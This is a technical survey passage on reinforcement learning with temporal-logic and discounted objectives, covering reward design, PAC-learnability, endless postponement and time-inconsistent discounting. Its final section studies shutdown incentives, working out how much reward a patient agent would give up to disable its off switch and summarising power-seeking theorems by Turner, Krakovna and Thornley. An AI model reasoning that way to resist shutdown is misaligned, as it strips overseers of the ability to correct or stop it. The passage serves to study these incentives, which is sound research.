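A designer who knows something about the environment can try to calculate suitable settings in advance. Shao and Kwiatkowska (2023), in *Sample Efficient Model-free Reinforcement Learning from LTL Specifications with Optimality Guarantees*, use a version of the two-factor scheme in which the reward for an accepting visit can grow with the number of visits so far, up to a cap $U$. After a reward of $r$ the discount factor is $1-r$, and elsewhere it is $\gamma$. They prove that some $U$ and $\gamma$ make the optimal policy maximise the satisfaction probability, and they suggest

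$$U = \frac{1}{C_{\text{fail}}}, \qquad \gamma = 1-\frac{1}{C_{\text{fail}}\,D + C_{\text{wait}}}.$$

$C_{\text{fail}}$ is the expected number of accepting visits before the agent enters a rejecting component. $C_{\text{wait}}$ is the expected number of non-accepting states the agent passes through before entering an accepting component. $D$ is the expected number of steps between accepting visits once the agent is in that component.

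One of their test environments is a grid in which a row of accepting squares leads to a dead end, while the right route goes through a gate that opens at random. For this grid, $C_{\text{fail}}$ and $C_{\text{wait}}$ are at most about 10 and $D$ is 1, which gives $U = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.95$. In their tests, the algorithm failed to find the best policy with $U = 0.5$ or $\gamma = 0.9$, but stricter settings of $U = 0.01$ or $\gamma = 0.995$ did no harm.

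For other environments, Shao and Kwiatkowska propose replacing $C_{\text{fail}}$ and $C_{\text{wait}}$ with $|S|/p_{\min}$ and $D$ with $|S|$, where $|S|$ is the number of states and $p_{\min}$ is the smallest nonzero transition probability. These substitutes can make the requirements on $U$ and $\gamma$ far stricter than necessary. In another of their tests, on a frozen lake of 64 squares, the agent moves as intended a third of the time and otherwise slips sideways. The formulas give $U \approx 0.005$ and $\gamma \approx 0.99992$, but the algorithm found the optimal policy with $U = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$.

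In other cases the formulas are not strict enough. Suppose one policy meets the goal with probability 0.6 and otherwise fails at once, while another makes ten accepting visits and then always fails. With $U = 1/10$ and the full reward for each visit, the second policy is worth $1-0.9^{10} \approx 0.65$ and the first only 0.6, so the agent prefers the policy that always fails. Setting $U$ to $\xi/C_{\text{fail}}$ is safer because $1-(1-U)^N \le UN$, which limits the reward from failing runs to $\xi$.

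The replacement for $C_{\text{fail}}$ can also be much too small. In the earlier six-state example, suppose the start is accepting and the final state is a rejecting dead end. The agent then visits the start about 100,000 times on average before it is trapped, whereas $|S|/p_{\min}$ is only $6/0.1 = 60$. A bound that holds in every environment must depend on $p_{\min}$ raised to a power that grows with the number of states.

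### Translating goals into average reward

Average reward avoids discounting, but a reward that depends only on the current move can't express every goal. Le, Wagner and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives*, prove this with the example of a car that should visit a petrol station exactly once. After its visit, a successful car stays where it is forever, so its average reward is the reward for staying put. A car that never visits the station has the same average, so no reward of this kind can distinguish the two, even if the designer knows every transition probability.

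A reward machine can express the goal of exactly one visit by giving a reward of 1 per step while the visit count is one. Le and colleagues extend this to every LTL goal. Their machine gives a reward of 1 on every step the agent spends in a suitable loop, whether or not the current state is accepting, because rewarding only accepting visits would favour fast cycles over reliable ones. A loop here is a set of product states that includes an accepting one, with a prescribed action for each state that keeps the agent visiting every state in the set forever.

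The prescribed actions keep the agent from earning full reward without meeting the goal. Suppose the goal is to visit state 1 again and again, and the agent in state 0 can either stay or go to state 1 and come back. If the machine rewarded every step in either state, the agent could earn the maximum by staying in state 0 forever. The machine instead prescribes going to state 1, and the agent earns nothing more once it departs from the prescription. A history has an average reward of 1 if the agent eventually settles in a loop and follows it, and 0 otherwise. A policy's average reward therefore never exceeds its satisfaction probability, and the best policy can make them equal.

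To construct this machine, the designer must know which transitions are possible, but not how likely they are. Le and colleagues remove this requirement by having the machine record every transition observed so far and recompute the loops after each discovery. Discovering a new transition also lets an agent that departed from a prescription earn rewards again. With this change, the number of machine states grows exponentially. Under the translation, a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best average reward is also within $\varepsilon$ of the best satisfaction probability.

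Le and colleagues then learn the average-reward policy by solving a series of discounted problems. In round $k$ they set $\gamma = 1-1/k$ and run a standard algorithm that finds a policy within $1/k$ of optimal and fails with probability at most $1/k^2$. These failure probabilities add up to less than 1.65 over all rounds, so with probability 1 only finitely many rounds fail. If a policy's average reward is $\Delta$ below the best, its discounted reward falls short of optimal by an amount that grows roughly like $\Delta k$, while the allowed error of $1/k$ shrinks. From some round onwards, every successful round therefore returns a policy with the best average reward.

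That round can come very late, because the effective horizon in round $k$ is only $k$ steps. In the earlier example, where the agent chooses between a slow but certain action and a 60% gamble, it switches to the slow action at about round 1,500 for $q = 0.001$ and round 1.5 million for $q = 10^{-6}$. The algorithm's output does not indicate when this switch happens.

### Unending tasks without resets

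The convergence proof for Differential Q-learning assumes the agent can get from any state to any other. This is often impossible in the product MDP, even when it is possible in the environment. For example, if the goal is "eventually always a, or eventually always not a", the automaton must choose one of the two and can't switch afterwards.

Kazemi and colleagues add an action that returns the automaton, but not the environment, to its initial state for a penalty. The method applies to goals that no finite stretch of earlier behaviour can spoil, such as "eventually reach g" or "visit g again and again". It excludes "always avoid b", because one mistake breaks that goal permanently. If the agent can reach every state of the environment from every other, the highest probability of satisfying a permitted goal is either 0 or 1. A reward of 1 per accepting transition is then safe, because there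 are no dead ends the agent might risk entering.

The penalty has to be large enough to stop the agent from resetting forever. If a policy resets on a fraction $p$ of steps and pays a penalty of $|c|$ each time, its average reward is at most $(1-p)-p|c|$. For a policy that resets once every 100 steps, this bound is negative if the penalty exceeds 99. To be certain that a penalty is large enough, the designer would need to know the lowest reset frequency among policies that keep resetting. In the experiments, a penalty of 1 was enough on eight of the ten tasks, while one task needed 150.

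In the experiments already mentioned, Kazemi and colleagues compared the method with those of Bozkurt and colleagues and of Hahn and colleagues, who reward reaching an added target state. In the tests without resets, they trained each method on each task with 200 random combinations of settings, for 10 million steps per combination. The new method had at least one combination on every task that led it to meet the goal with probability 1, while on many tasks no combination worked for the earlier methods. In a second comparison, they tuned each method by hand and allowed only the earlier ones to reset the environment. The new method was the fastest on three of the ten tasks and tied on a fourth. It took 1 second on a small frozen lake, against 10 and 20 for the others, but 16 seconds on the double grid, where the others took about 3.

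The same paper combines a temporal-logic goal with an ordinary reward. Suppose an agent earns 1 per step in one state but must visit another again and again. It can meet the goal and still have an average reward of 1 by letting the gap between visits grow without limit. A policy with a fixed gap always earns less. To obtain a fixed-gap policy, Kazemi and colleagues interrupt the agent with a small probability at each step, then reduce its reward until it makes an accepting transition. The lower this probability is, the closer the policy comes to the best average reward.

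### Discounting the logic itself

Another approach is to change what the goal means. Alur, Bastani and colleagues (2023), in *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL*, study a logic in which each temporal operator has a discount factor $\lambda$ below one. A history no longer meets a goal or fails it, but receives a value between 0 and 1:

| Formula | Value of a history |
|---|---|
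| $F_\lambda\, p$ ("eventually p") | $\lambda^n$ if p first holds at step $n$; 0 if it never does |
| $G_\lambda\, p$ ("always p") | $1-\lambda^n$ if p first fails at step $n$; 1 if it never does |
| $F_\lambda\, p$ and $G_\lambda\, q$ | The smaller of the two values |

The advantage of discounting is that distant events hardly matter. Two histories that agree for the first $T$ steps differ in value by at most about $\lambda^T$, which is below 0.01 after 459 steps at $\lambda = 0.99$. A learner can therefore treat the goal as a problem with a fixed horizon. Alur and colleagues prove that it can find a nearly optimal policy from a number of samples that doesn't depend on the transition probabilities. That number may still be enormous, because their construction has a separate state for every possible sequence of observations up to the horizon.

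The drawback is that the distortion becomes part of the definition. Because the value of $F_\lambda\, p$ is exactly the discounted reward for reaching p, preferring a quick gamble to a slow certainty can be correct by definition. Impossible goals can also have positive value. "Always p, and eventually not p" is a contradiction, but at $\lambda = 0.99$ an agent that keeps p true for 69 steps and then makes it false receives a value of about 0.5.

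If the operators have different discount factors, the best policy may need unlimited memory. In one of Alur and colleagues' examples, an agent waits for a random time, then chooses how long to stay in a second state before moving to a third. With factors of 0.9 and 0.99, it should stay about 69 steps if it didn't wait and 127 if it waited 10 steps. The best length of stay keeps growing with the wait, so the agent has to count the wait without limit. If all operators share one discount factor, a finite reward machine reproduces the logic's values exactly, and any discounted learning algorithm can use that machine.

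### What finite samples can guarantee

For ordinary LTL, no choice of reward or discount can provide the kind of guarantee that discounted LTL allows. In *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) ask which goals are "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learnable. This requires a learner that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, returns a policy whose probability of satisfying the goal is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible. The bound on the number of samples it needs must be polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$, $1/\delta$ and the numbers of states and actions, and must hold for all transition probabilities. They prove that an LTL goal is PAC-learnable exactly when there is a fixed $H$ such that the first $H$ steps of any history determine whether it meets the goal. "Stay upright for 100 steps" satisfies this condition, but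 "always stay upright" and "eventually reach g" do not.

The proof uses two environments that are hard to tell apart. In both, the agent starts in a waiting state with two actions. In the first, action 1 leads to the goal with probability $p$ and action 2 leads to a trap with probability $p$; otherwise the agent stays where it is. In the second, the actions are swapped. Repeating the right action eventually reaches the goal with probability 1, while repeating the wrong one never does.

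Until the learner sees a transition out of the waiting state, it can only guess. After $N$ samples, the chance that it has seen none is $(1-p)^N$, and in at least one of the two environments its guess is then wrong at least half the time. To keep the chance of error below $\delta$, it needs $\tfrac12(1-p)^N \le \delta$, or

$$N \ge \frac{\ln(2\delta)}{\ln(1-p)}.$$

For $\delta = 0.1$, this is 1,609 samples at $p = 0.001$ and 1.6 million at $p = 10^{-6}$. No fixed $N$ is enough for every $p$. Yang and colleagues label the states differently to extend the argument to every goal that cannot be decided within any fixed horizon. The result applies to all algorithms, including those that can sample any state and action directly.

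They also tested published algorithms, including Bozkurt and colleagues', on this problem with $p$ between 0.1 and 0.001. The number of samples needed for a 90% chance of a nearly optimal policy rose steeply as $p$ fell.

The same argument explains the choice of the second factor in two-factor schemes. Yang and colleagues conjecture that objectives that only approach LTL in a limit are PAC-learnable when their settings are fixed. This is plausible if every step is discounted, but discounting every step leads to the wrong policy when $q$ is small. If the second factor is one, the scaled value of an "eventually" goal equals its satisfaction probability, so learning to maximise it is as hard as learning the original goal.

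Learning in the limit is compatible with the impossibility result because it is a weaker guarantee than PAC learning. The series of discounted problems eventually gives the right policy for each value of $p$, but how long this takes depends on $p$. A PAC learner would have to fix its number of samples without knowing $p$. Because $p$ is unknown, an observer of the series also never knows whether the current policy is already the right one.

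Further assumptions can restore a finite guarantee. Yang and colleagues describe an algorithm by Fu and Topcu that requires knowing how long the environment takes to reach a steady state, and one by Brázdil and colleagues that requires a lower bound on the nonzero transition probabilities. The 2026 certification result of Akshay and colleagues also requires such a lower bound. Without such knowledge, an algorithm can still report a guaranteed minimum for its policy's performance. Ashok and colleagues' method does this for "eventually" goals within a given time budget, but the error bound can be as large as 1, which gives no information about the policy.

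## When patient agents postpone forever

Some schemes for temporal-logic goals don't discount the steps on which an agent makes no progress. This removes the bias against slow but reliable policies, but it also removes the penalty for delay, so an agent may never act even if it knows the correct value of every action.

### A goal that is always one step away

*Value Functions for Temporal Logic* (Sharpless et al., 2026) gives an example with two states, 0 and 1. At each step the agent chooses which state to be in next, and its goal is to reach state 1 eventually. It can get there in one step from either state, so the best achievable value is 1 in both. Staying in state 0 also has a value of 1, because the agent can still go to state 1 on the next step. An agent that picks any action with the highest value can therefore stay in state 0 on every step and never reach its goal.

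The values here are correct, although setting $\gamma = 1$ can also make an algorithm settle on false ones. The value of waiting is the return the agent would get if it waited now and acted well later. But later it faces the same tie and can choose to wait again.

In *Maximizing the probability of attaining a target prior to extinction* (2009), a policy is optimal exactly when it is both "thrifty" and "equalizing". It is thrifty if none of its actions lowers the best achievable value, and equalizing if the agent eventually collects that value instead of only keeping it achievable. Staying in state 0 forever is thrifty but not equalizing, so it is not optimal.

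So and colleagues repair the policy by preferring the fastest success. They add a countdown timer and, for each $n = 0, 1, 2, \dots$, calculate the best value the agent can achieve within $n$ steps. They then find the smallest $n$ at which this equals the value without a time limit, and the agent takes the best action for that $n$. From state 0, the value is 0 with no steps left and 1 with one step left, so $n = 1$. With one step left, waiting has value 0, so the agent goes. The agent doesn't need to track the timer while acting, because it can store the chosen action for each state in advance. Goals that require repeated visits need the same repair, since an agent could otherwise put off the next visit forever.

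In a finite MDP, Blackwell optimality leads to the same preference. With a reward of 1 on arrival at step $N$ and $\varepsilon = 1-\gamma$, a policy's discounted value is

$$\mathbb{E}[\gamma^N] = \Pr(\text{arrival}) - \varepsilon\,\mathbb{E}[N\,\mathbf{1}\{\text{arrival}\}] + \dots$$

A Blackwell-optimal policy therefore has the highest chance of success and, among policies that tie on this, the shortest expected time to success. In the two-state example, going now is worth $\gamma$ and going one step later is worth $\gamma^2$, so any discount factor strictly between 0 and 1 makes going now the better choice.

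So and colleagues also use these values as a filter, which overrides another controller's action only if that action would put the goal out of reach. The filter can't prevent endless postponement, because waiting keeps the goal within reach. They prove that it guarantees success if the goal contains no "eventually" or "until", or if every such part has a deadline. In a test with a small drone, filtering for the full goal succeeded where filtering for safety alone did not. But the guarantee doesn't cover that goal, because it included repeated visits without deadlines.

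### A reward that keeps growing

With infinitely many states, there may be no fastest success to prefer. An example is the earlier one-off reward that grows the longer the agent waits. Stopping after $n$ steps pays $n/(n+1)$, and the agent earns nothing before or after that. Stopping after $n$ steps has a discounted value of $\gamma^n n/(n+1)$, so waiting one more step is better only if

$$\gamma\,\frac{n+1}{n+2} > \frac{n}{n+1}, \quad\text{that is,}\quad 1-\gamma < \frac{1}{(n+1)^2}.$$

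The agent therefore stops once $n+1 \ge 1/\sqrt{1-\gamma}$. When the two sides are equal, it is indifferent between stopping and waiting one more step:

| Discount factor | Effective horizon (steps) | Stops after (steps) | Reward on stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 100 | 9 or 10 | 0.90 or 0.91 |
| 0.9999 | 10,000 | 99 or 100 | 0.99 |
| 0.999999 | 1,000,000 | 999 or 1,000 | 0.999 |

Each increase in $\gamma$ in the table brings a higher reward, but as $\gamma$ approaches one, the policies approach "always wait", which earns nothing and is the worst policy possible. This happens because, for any step $n$, an agent with a high enough $\gamma$ waits at that step. Hutter warns that a limit policy can perform very poorly in this way, so the designer has to fix some $\gamma$ below one in advance.

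No policy is Blackwell optimal here. Stopping after $n$ steps is worse than stopping after $n+1$ for every $\gamma$ above $1-1/(n+1)^2$, and never stopping is worse than both. Choosing the stopping time at random doesn't help, because the expected return is only an average of the returns from fixed stopping times. Blackwell's existence proof doesn't apply because the reward depends on how long the agent has waited, which creates infinitely many states. If the reward stopped growing after $N$ steps, the problem could be written as a finite MDP. The Blackwell-optimal policy would then be to wait $N$ steps and stop, with $\gamma_{\text{bw}} = 1-1/N^2$, which is 0.999999 for $N = 1{,}000$.

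An undiscounted agent can get arbitrarily close to a reward of 1 by waiting longer before it stops, but no stopping time gives it exactly 1, so a countdown timer doesn't help. To rule out such cases, So and colleagues assume that the scores from which they build their goals take only finitely many values. Without that assumption, they note, one can still find policies within any chosen $\varepsilon$ of the best. For example, stopping after 99 steps gives a reward within 0.01 of 1.

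The same is true if $n/(n+1)$ is the chance of reaching a goal instead of a reward. *Memoryless Strategies in Stochastic Reachability Games* (2024) notes that an MDP with a countably infinite state space may have no optimal strategy for reaching a goal, although it has nearly optimal ones that need no memory. The designer then has to choose $\varepsilon$, the allowed shortfall from the optimal value, which in this example fixes a stopping date just as choosing $\gamma$ would.

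### The procrastination paradox

An agent can also postpone forever because it trusts its own later decisions. Eliezer Yudkowsky described this as the procrastination paradox in 2013, and *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) gives a short version. An agent wants to make sure that it eventually presses a button, but doesn't care when. If it does nothing now, it will run the same program and face the same choice on the next step. It reasons that it will then either press the button or have found an argument that it will still press it later. Either way the button gets pressed, so the agent concludes that it can safely do nothing now. It reasons the same way on every step, so it never presses the button.

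The agents that Fallenstein and Soares study depart from a safe default action only if they can prove the alternative is at least as good. To justify leaving a decision to a later version of itself, such an agent must assume that whatever the later version proves is true. If both versions use the same formal theory, this assumption lets the theory prove its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a theory of this kind can do that only if it is inconsistent.

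An agent that reasons in standard set theory can't make the assumption, so it can't justify waiting and presses the button. But it also can't justify harmless changes to its own program. Researchers call this second problem the Löbian obstacle, after a related theorem by Martin Löb. Any solution has to avoid bringing the paradox back.

One partial solution uses a sequence of theories, where an agent reasoning with one theory trusts only the next weaker one. An agent that starts seven levels up can hand over to a later version seven times. At the bottom level it can no longer justify waiting, so it has to press the button, as if a timer had run out. A comment on the Alignment Forum post *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* points out more generally that the agent's argument is a recursion without a base case. If the chain of later versions has to end, for instance because the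 universe is finite, the agent eventually presses the button.

Another solution allows an endless sequence of versions, each trusting the next, but only about claims that a finite history could refute, such as "the agent never destroys the world". This rules out claims like "the agent eventually presses the button". Discounting helps because, when the weights have a finite sum, rewards after step $T$ can add no more than the remaining weight. Finitely many rewards are therefore enough to show when a plan's discounted value is lower than the default action's. Fallenstein and Soares use this to let their agents compare discounted values across an unlimited number of rewrites. The deadlines in So and colleagues' filter have the same effect, because a finite history can refute the claim that something will happen by a deadline.

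Fallenstein and Soares report that the paradox also arises, in almost the same form, in a system by Paul Christiano and colleagues that uses probabilities instead of formal proofs.

### Horizons for universal agents

A universal agent is meant to do well in any computable environment, so its designer can't fit its horizon to a particular task. Hutter raised this problem in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000) and returned to it in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2007). If the designer knows how long the agent will run, maximising total reward over that lifetime is correct. But the designer often doesn't know the lifetime, because how long people are willing to run an agent depends on how well it does.

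Hutter shows that an agent with an infinite lifetime can postpone reward forever. Suppose an agent that works for $s$ days in a row can then take up to $s^2$ days of holiday, and only holidays bring reward. With a lifetime of 110 days, the best plan is to work for 10 days and rest for 100. An agent that keeps working for two days and resting for four gets only about 73 days of holiday. With a lifetime of 10,100 days, the best plan is to work for the first 100. As the lifetime grows without limit, the initial stretch of work does too, and an agent that follows the limiting policy never takes a holiday.

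Average reward doesn't solve this, because on any given day the agent can put off its holiday until tomorrow without lowering its long-run average.

Discounting by a constant factor ensures the agent eventually takes a holiday, but it introduces an arbitrary time scale of $1/(1-\gamma)$. Hutter therefore also considers weights such as $1/k^2$ at age $k$, which give the agent the growing horizon described earlier. He compares this agent to people, who at age $k$ rarely plan more than $k$ years ahead.

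The earlier stopping example shows how such an agent behaves. Let the weight at age $k$ be $1/(k(k+1))$, and suppose the agent is $a$ steps old when the reward starts to grow. After $n$ steps, it waits for another only if

$$a > 2n^2+3n.$$

It therefore stops after one step if $a = 1$ and after 22 steps if $a = 1{,}000$. An agent of any age eventually stops, but a young one gets only half the available reward.

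*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* favours the more extreme weight $2^{-K(k)}$, where $K(k)$ is the length of the shortest program that outputs $k$. The resulting horizon grows faster than any computable function. Hutter leaves open whether the choice matters much in practice, as long as the horizon is very long and simple to describe. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) extends its results to weights that shrink faster than a geometric sequence, which excludes $1/k^2$.

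In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Hutter and Shane Legg propose replacing explicit discounting with a restriction to environments whose total reward is limited. This avoids infinite sums, but an agent can still postpone forever, since the stopping example meets the restriction with a total reward that never exceeds 1.

For the undiscounted case, *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) instead requires the expected reward still to come to shrink to zero over time under each policy. The paper states that an optimal policy then exists, but the undiscounted stopping example is a counterexample. The reward still to come is zero once an agent has stopped after $n$ steps, and it is always zero for an agent that never stops, yet no policy is optimal. The theorem would hold if the reward still to come had to shrink to zero at a common rate under all policies. Weights with a finite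 sum guarantee this when rewards are bounded.

### Plans that change as time passes

An agent may also postpone forever because its preferences change as a reward gets closer. Suppose it gives a reward $t$ steps away a weight of $1/(1+t)$, a form of hyperbolic discounting. It prefers a reward of 1 now to a reward of 2 in two steps, because the later reward is worth only $2/3$. Ten steps earlier, the two rewards are worth $1/11 \approx 0.09$ and $2/13 \approx 0.15$, so the agent plans to wait for the 2. One step before the smaller reward, the two are worth the same, and when the smaller reward becomes available, the agent takes it. With a constant discount factor $\gamma$, the agent prefers the 2 whenever $\gamma^2 > 1/2$, however far away both rewards are.

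People often show the same reversal. Lattimore and Hutter cite evidence that many prefer \$110 in 31 days to \$100 in 30 days, but would choose \$100 today over \$110 tomorrow.

In *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation*, Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues (2017) observed endless postponement in a simulated agent. On each step, the agent could take a reward of 4 or move along a path that paid 1,000 on the sixth step. Under one hyperbolic discounting setting, it planned on each of the 200 steps to take the 4 once more and then set off along the path. It never set off, and collected 792 instead of the 33,000 it could have earned.

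The reported setting doesn't produce this plan under the paper's own formula, but steeper discounting does. With weights of $1/(1+10t)$, setting off now is worth $1{,}000/51 \approx 19.6$. Taking one more small reward first is worth $4 + 1{,}000/61 \approx 20.4$, and taking two is worth only 18.4. The agent therefore plans to leave on the next step, but when that step comes, the same calculation leads it to postpone again.

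Which kinds of discounting avoid such reversals? Let $d_t^k$ be the weight that an agent at step $k$ gives to a reward at step $t$. Lattimore and Hutter prove that its plans stay consistent in every environment exactly when

$$d_t^k = \alpha_k\, d_t^1 \quad\text{for all } t \ge k,$$

where $\alpha_k$ is a positive number that doesn't depend on $t$. In other words, the relative weights of any two future dates must never change.

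This is sufficient because multiplying all the weights by the same number doesn't change which plan is best. It is also necessary. Suppose the agent at first values reward at step 20 half as much as reward at step 10, but later values it two thirds as much. Given a choice between a reward of 1 at step 10 and a reward of 1.75 at step 20, it first prefers the smaller reward, since $1.75/2 = 0.875$, and then switches to the larger one, since $1.75 \times 2/3 \approx 1.17$.

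If the weights depend only on the delay, only constant discounting meets this condition, as the economist Robert Strotz showed in 1955. Let $w_t$ be the weight of a reward $t$ steps away. After one step, rewards that were $t$ and $t+1$ steps away are $t-1$ and $t$ steps away. Their relative weight stays the same only if $w_{t+1}/w_t = w_t/w_{t-1}$, so every step of delay must multiply the weight by the same factor.

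Weights tied to fixed dates are consistent whatever their shape. This covers the $1/k^2$ weights described above and a lifetime that ends on a known date, but not a horizon that moves forward with the agent. Lattimore and Hutter bound the loss from inconsistency by adding up the differences between the weights the agent uses at different times, so small departures, such as rounding errors in $\gamma$, do little harm.

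However, consistency doesn't ensure that an agent ever acts. An undiscounted agent weights every date equally, which satisfies the condition, but it can still wait forever in the stopping example.

### Committing, re-planning and foreseeing

An agent with inconsistent weights can follow its original plan, re-plan at every step as if it would keep to each new plan, or predict what it will later choose and plan around that. Lattimore and Hutter compare these approaches in a three-step example. The agent can take a reward of 4 immediately and nothing afterwards, or take 1 and continue. If it continues, it can take 3 on the second step, or 1 on the second and 3 on the third. At first it gives the three steps weights of 2, 1 and 2, but at the second step it gives the last two steps weights of 3 and 1.

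| Agent | Rewards | Value by its original weights |
|---|---|---|
| Carries out its first plan | 1, 1, 3 | 9 |
| Re-plans naively | 1, 3, 0 | 5 |
| Foresees its re-planning | 4, 0, 0 | 8 |

The naive agent continues because it expects to collect the 3 on the last step, but by the second step its weights have changed and it takes the earlier 3 instead. An agent that foresees this change takes the 4 at once. It would do even better if it could commit to the original plan, so it would give up to 1 unit of value for that ability. If the weights are consistent, all three approaches give the same value.

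Foresight can also prevent endless postponement, but it may not determine a single policy. In the stopping example, the reward for stopping is 1/2 at step 1, 2/3 at step 2, and so on. An agent with a moving horizon of two steps never stops if it re-plans naively. With foresight, the same agent waits if it expects to stop on the next step, because the reward will be slightly higher. If it expects to wait on the next step, it stops now, because any later reward lies beyond its horizon.

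This leaves exactly two policies that the agent would never have reason to abandon. One stops at the first odd step, for a reward of 1/2, and the other stops at the first even step, for 2/3. At step 1 the agent would prefer the 2/3, but the theory doesn't make its later decisions follow that choice. Lattimore and Hutter regard this ambiguity as another reason to use time-consistent discounting from the start.

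## Patience and the incentive to avoid shutdown

Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 on every step, but there is a 10% chance that its operators will shut it down before the next one. After a shutdown it earns nothing. If it keeps running, its rewards from the next step onwards are worth $\gamma+\gamma^2+\dots = \gamma/(1-\gamma)$. To remove the risk, it would therefore give up as much as

$$0.1\cdot\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}$$

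of its present reward. This is 0.9 at $\gamma = 0.9$, 9.9 at 0.99 and 99.9 at 0.999. With a cut-off horizon of $H$ steps, the limit is $0.1(H-1)$. An agent that maximises average reward would pay any one-off price, because a single payment doesn't affect its long-run average, while a 10% chance of shutdown lowers the expected average from 1 to 0.9.

If the agent faces the same risk on every step, disabling the off switch permanently is worth even more. The agent's rewards are worth $1/(1-0.9\gamma)$ with the risk and $1/(1-\gamma)$ without it. The difference is 4.7 at $\gamma = 0.9$, 91 at 0.99 and 990 at 0.999.

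Patience increases how much an agent has at stake in a shutdown, but its rewards determine whether it prefers to shut down or keep running. An agent that loses 1 on every step would give up as much reward to raise its chance of shutdown by 10 percentage points as an equally patient agent that gains 1 on every step would give up to lower its chance by the same amount.

### How many reward functions favour survival

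In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) fix the states and transitions of a finite MDP and count the reward functions that make avoiding shutdown optimal. They represent shutdown as a terminal state, which the agent can never leave. Every state has a reward, including the shutdown state, so the agent keeps receiving that state's reward after shutdown.

For example, suppose an agent can either shut down or enter a corridor that leads to three rooms, and it can stay in any of the rooms forever. The corridor doesn't affect the average reward, so an agent that maximizes average reward chooses whichever of the four final states has the highest reward. Any four different rewards can be assigned to these states in 24 ways. Shutdown has the highest reward in 6 of them, and the agent stays on in the other 18.

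Turner and colleagues prove a general version by pairing reward functions. Whenever shutdown is best, swapping its reward with that of the first room makes the room best. Each reward function that favours shutdown therefore has its own partner that favours survival. They say that "most" reward functions favour survival when, among all the rearrangements of any given reward function, at least as many favour survival as favour shutdown. In Pac-Man, dying leads to a single "game over" state while staying alive keeps thousands of others within reach, so most reward functions favour staying alive in this sense.

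This count gives every rearrangement equal weight, but designers don't choose reward functions at random. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to choose good ones.

Patience matters because the agent has to value the rooms it could reach later. Suppose the corridor takes $d$ steps and leads to $n$ rooms, and all rewards are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The best room then has an expected reward of $n/(n+1)$, and the probability that staying on is optimal is

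$$\frac12+\gamma^d\left(\frac{n}{n+1}-\frac12\right).$$

With 99 rooms at the end of a 100-step corridor, the agent avoids shutdown barely more than 50% of the time at $\gamma = 0.9$, 68% at 0.99 and 94% at 0.999. A myopic agent compares only the first corridor state with the shutdown state, so it chooses each half the time.

Turner and colleagues prove less about discount factors just below one than about $\gamma = 1$. They define an agent's power in a state as its average ability to achieve a range of goals from there. They show that power changes continuously with $\gamma$, so an action that leads to strictly more power at $\gamma = 1$ also does so when $\gamma$ is close enough to one. They leave open how their count of average-optimal policies relates to optimal policies near $\gamma = 1$.

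In the corridor example, a Blackwell-optimal policy, which is optimal for every $\gamma$ close enough to 1, always has the best average reward. It therefore avoids shutdown whenever some room has a higher reward than the shutdown state. A reward function has finitely many rearrangements, each with its own threshold for $\gamma$. Above the highest threshold, the number of rearrangements for which the agent avoids shutdown is the same as for average reward. But no single $\gamma$ is high enough for every reward function. If the best room yields 1 per step, the shutdown state yields 0.99 per step, and the agent must cross a one-step corridor with no reward to reach the room, it avoids shutdown only if $\gamma$ exceeds 0.99.

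Turner and colleagues also prove a result that holds for every discount factor and for Blackwell-optimal policies, but it requires one choice to offer a full copy of the other's options. Turner's later thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the theory to agents that don't behave optimally.

In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) apply a similar argument to situations the agent never met during training. They assume that the agent is equally likely to have learned any reward function that fits its training. If a reward function favours shutdown in the new situation, they swap the shutdown state's reward with that of a state the agent can keep revisiting. The agent collects the shutdown state's reward only once but the other state's reward on every visit, so the swapped function favours staying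 on if $\gamma$ is high enough. If the agent needs ten extra steps to reach the other state and can then stay there, any $\gamma$ above about 0.84 is enough, provided no rewards are negative.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects to the assumption that reward functions are equally likely. Trained agents generalise from experience, so an agent that has learned not to steal a garden snake is also unlikely to steal an albino one, even if it has never seen one. Similarly, an agent that has learned to obey shutdown requests may obey them in new situations. This is a strong objection to treating a count of reward functions as a probability. The theorems show that many reward functions favour avoiding shutdown, but forecasting also requires evidence about which ones training produces.

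### What an agent will sacrifice to control its off switch

In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) asks which patterns of preference would lead an agent to interfere with a shutdown button. The agent can leave the button alone, try to stop someone from pressing it, or try to cause someone to press it. Thornley proves three theorems about such agents.

Under the First Theorem, an agent that prefers what follows when nobody presses the shutdown button reliably tries to prevent a press, and an agent that prefers what follows a press tries to cause one. The theorem assumes that the agent thinks at least one step ahead and that its preferences are transitive and don't depend on which other options are available. It also assumes that the agent prefers higher chances of outcomes it likes more, is indifferent to moving probability between outcomes it likes equally, and doesn't care whether it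 has tampered with the button, only what happens as a result.

The Second Theorem shows that a useful agent will rarely be indifferent to the shutdown button. Its main assumption is completeness, which rules out options that the agent can't rank against each other. Thornley's example is an agent that discovers between zero and five facts in either a short life or a long one, and prefers more facts to fewer in lives of the same length. If it is indifferent between three facts in a short life and two in a long one, it must prefer three in a long life to three in a short one. It can be indifferent in at most six of the 36 possible pairings of a short life with a long one.

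The Third Theorem concerns costs. Tampering with a button takes time and resources, which might discourage an agent from doing it. Thornley represents each life by the utility the agent gets at each step and defines patience by the trades it would accept:

1. It would give up $e$ at an earlier step to gain $ke$ at a later one.
2. It would refuse to gain $e$ at the earlier step if this cost it $le$ at the later one.

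Suppose the agent's preferences are complete, transitive and independent of the other options, and depend only on its utilities and the time of shutdown. Then the agent either prefers losing $e$ early and gaining $ke$ later to a shutdown just before the later step, or prefers that shutdown to gaining $e$ early and losing $le$ later, or both. It gives up $e$ to avoid the shutdown in the first case and to cause it in the second.

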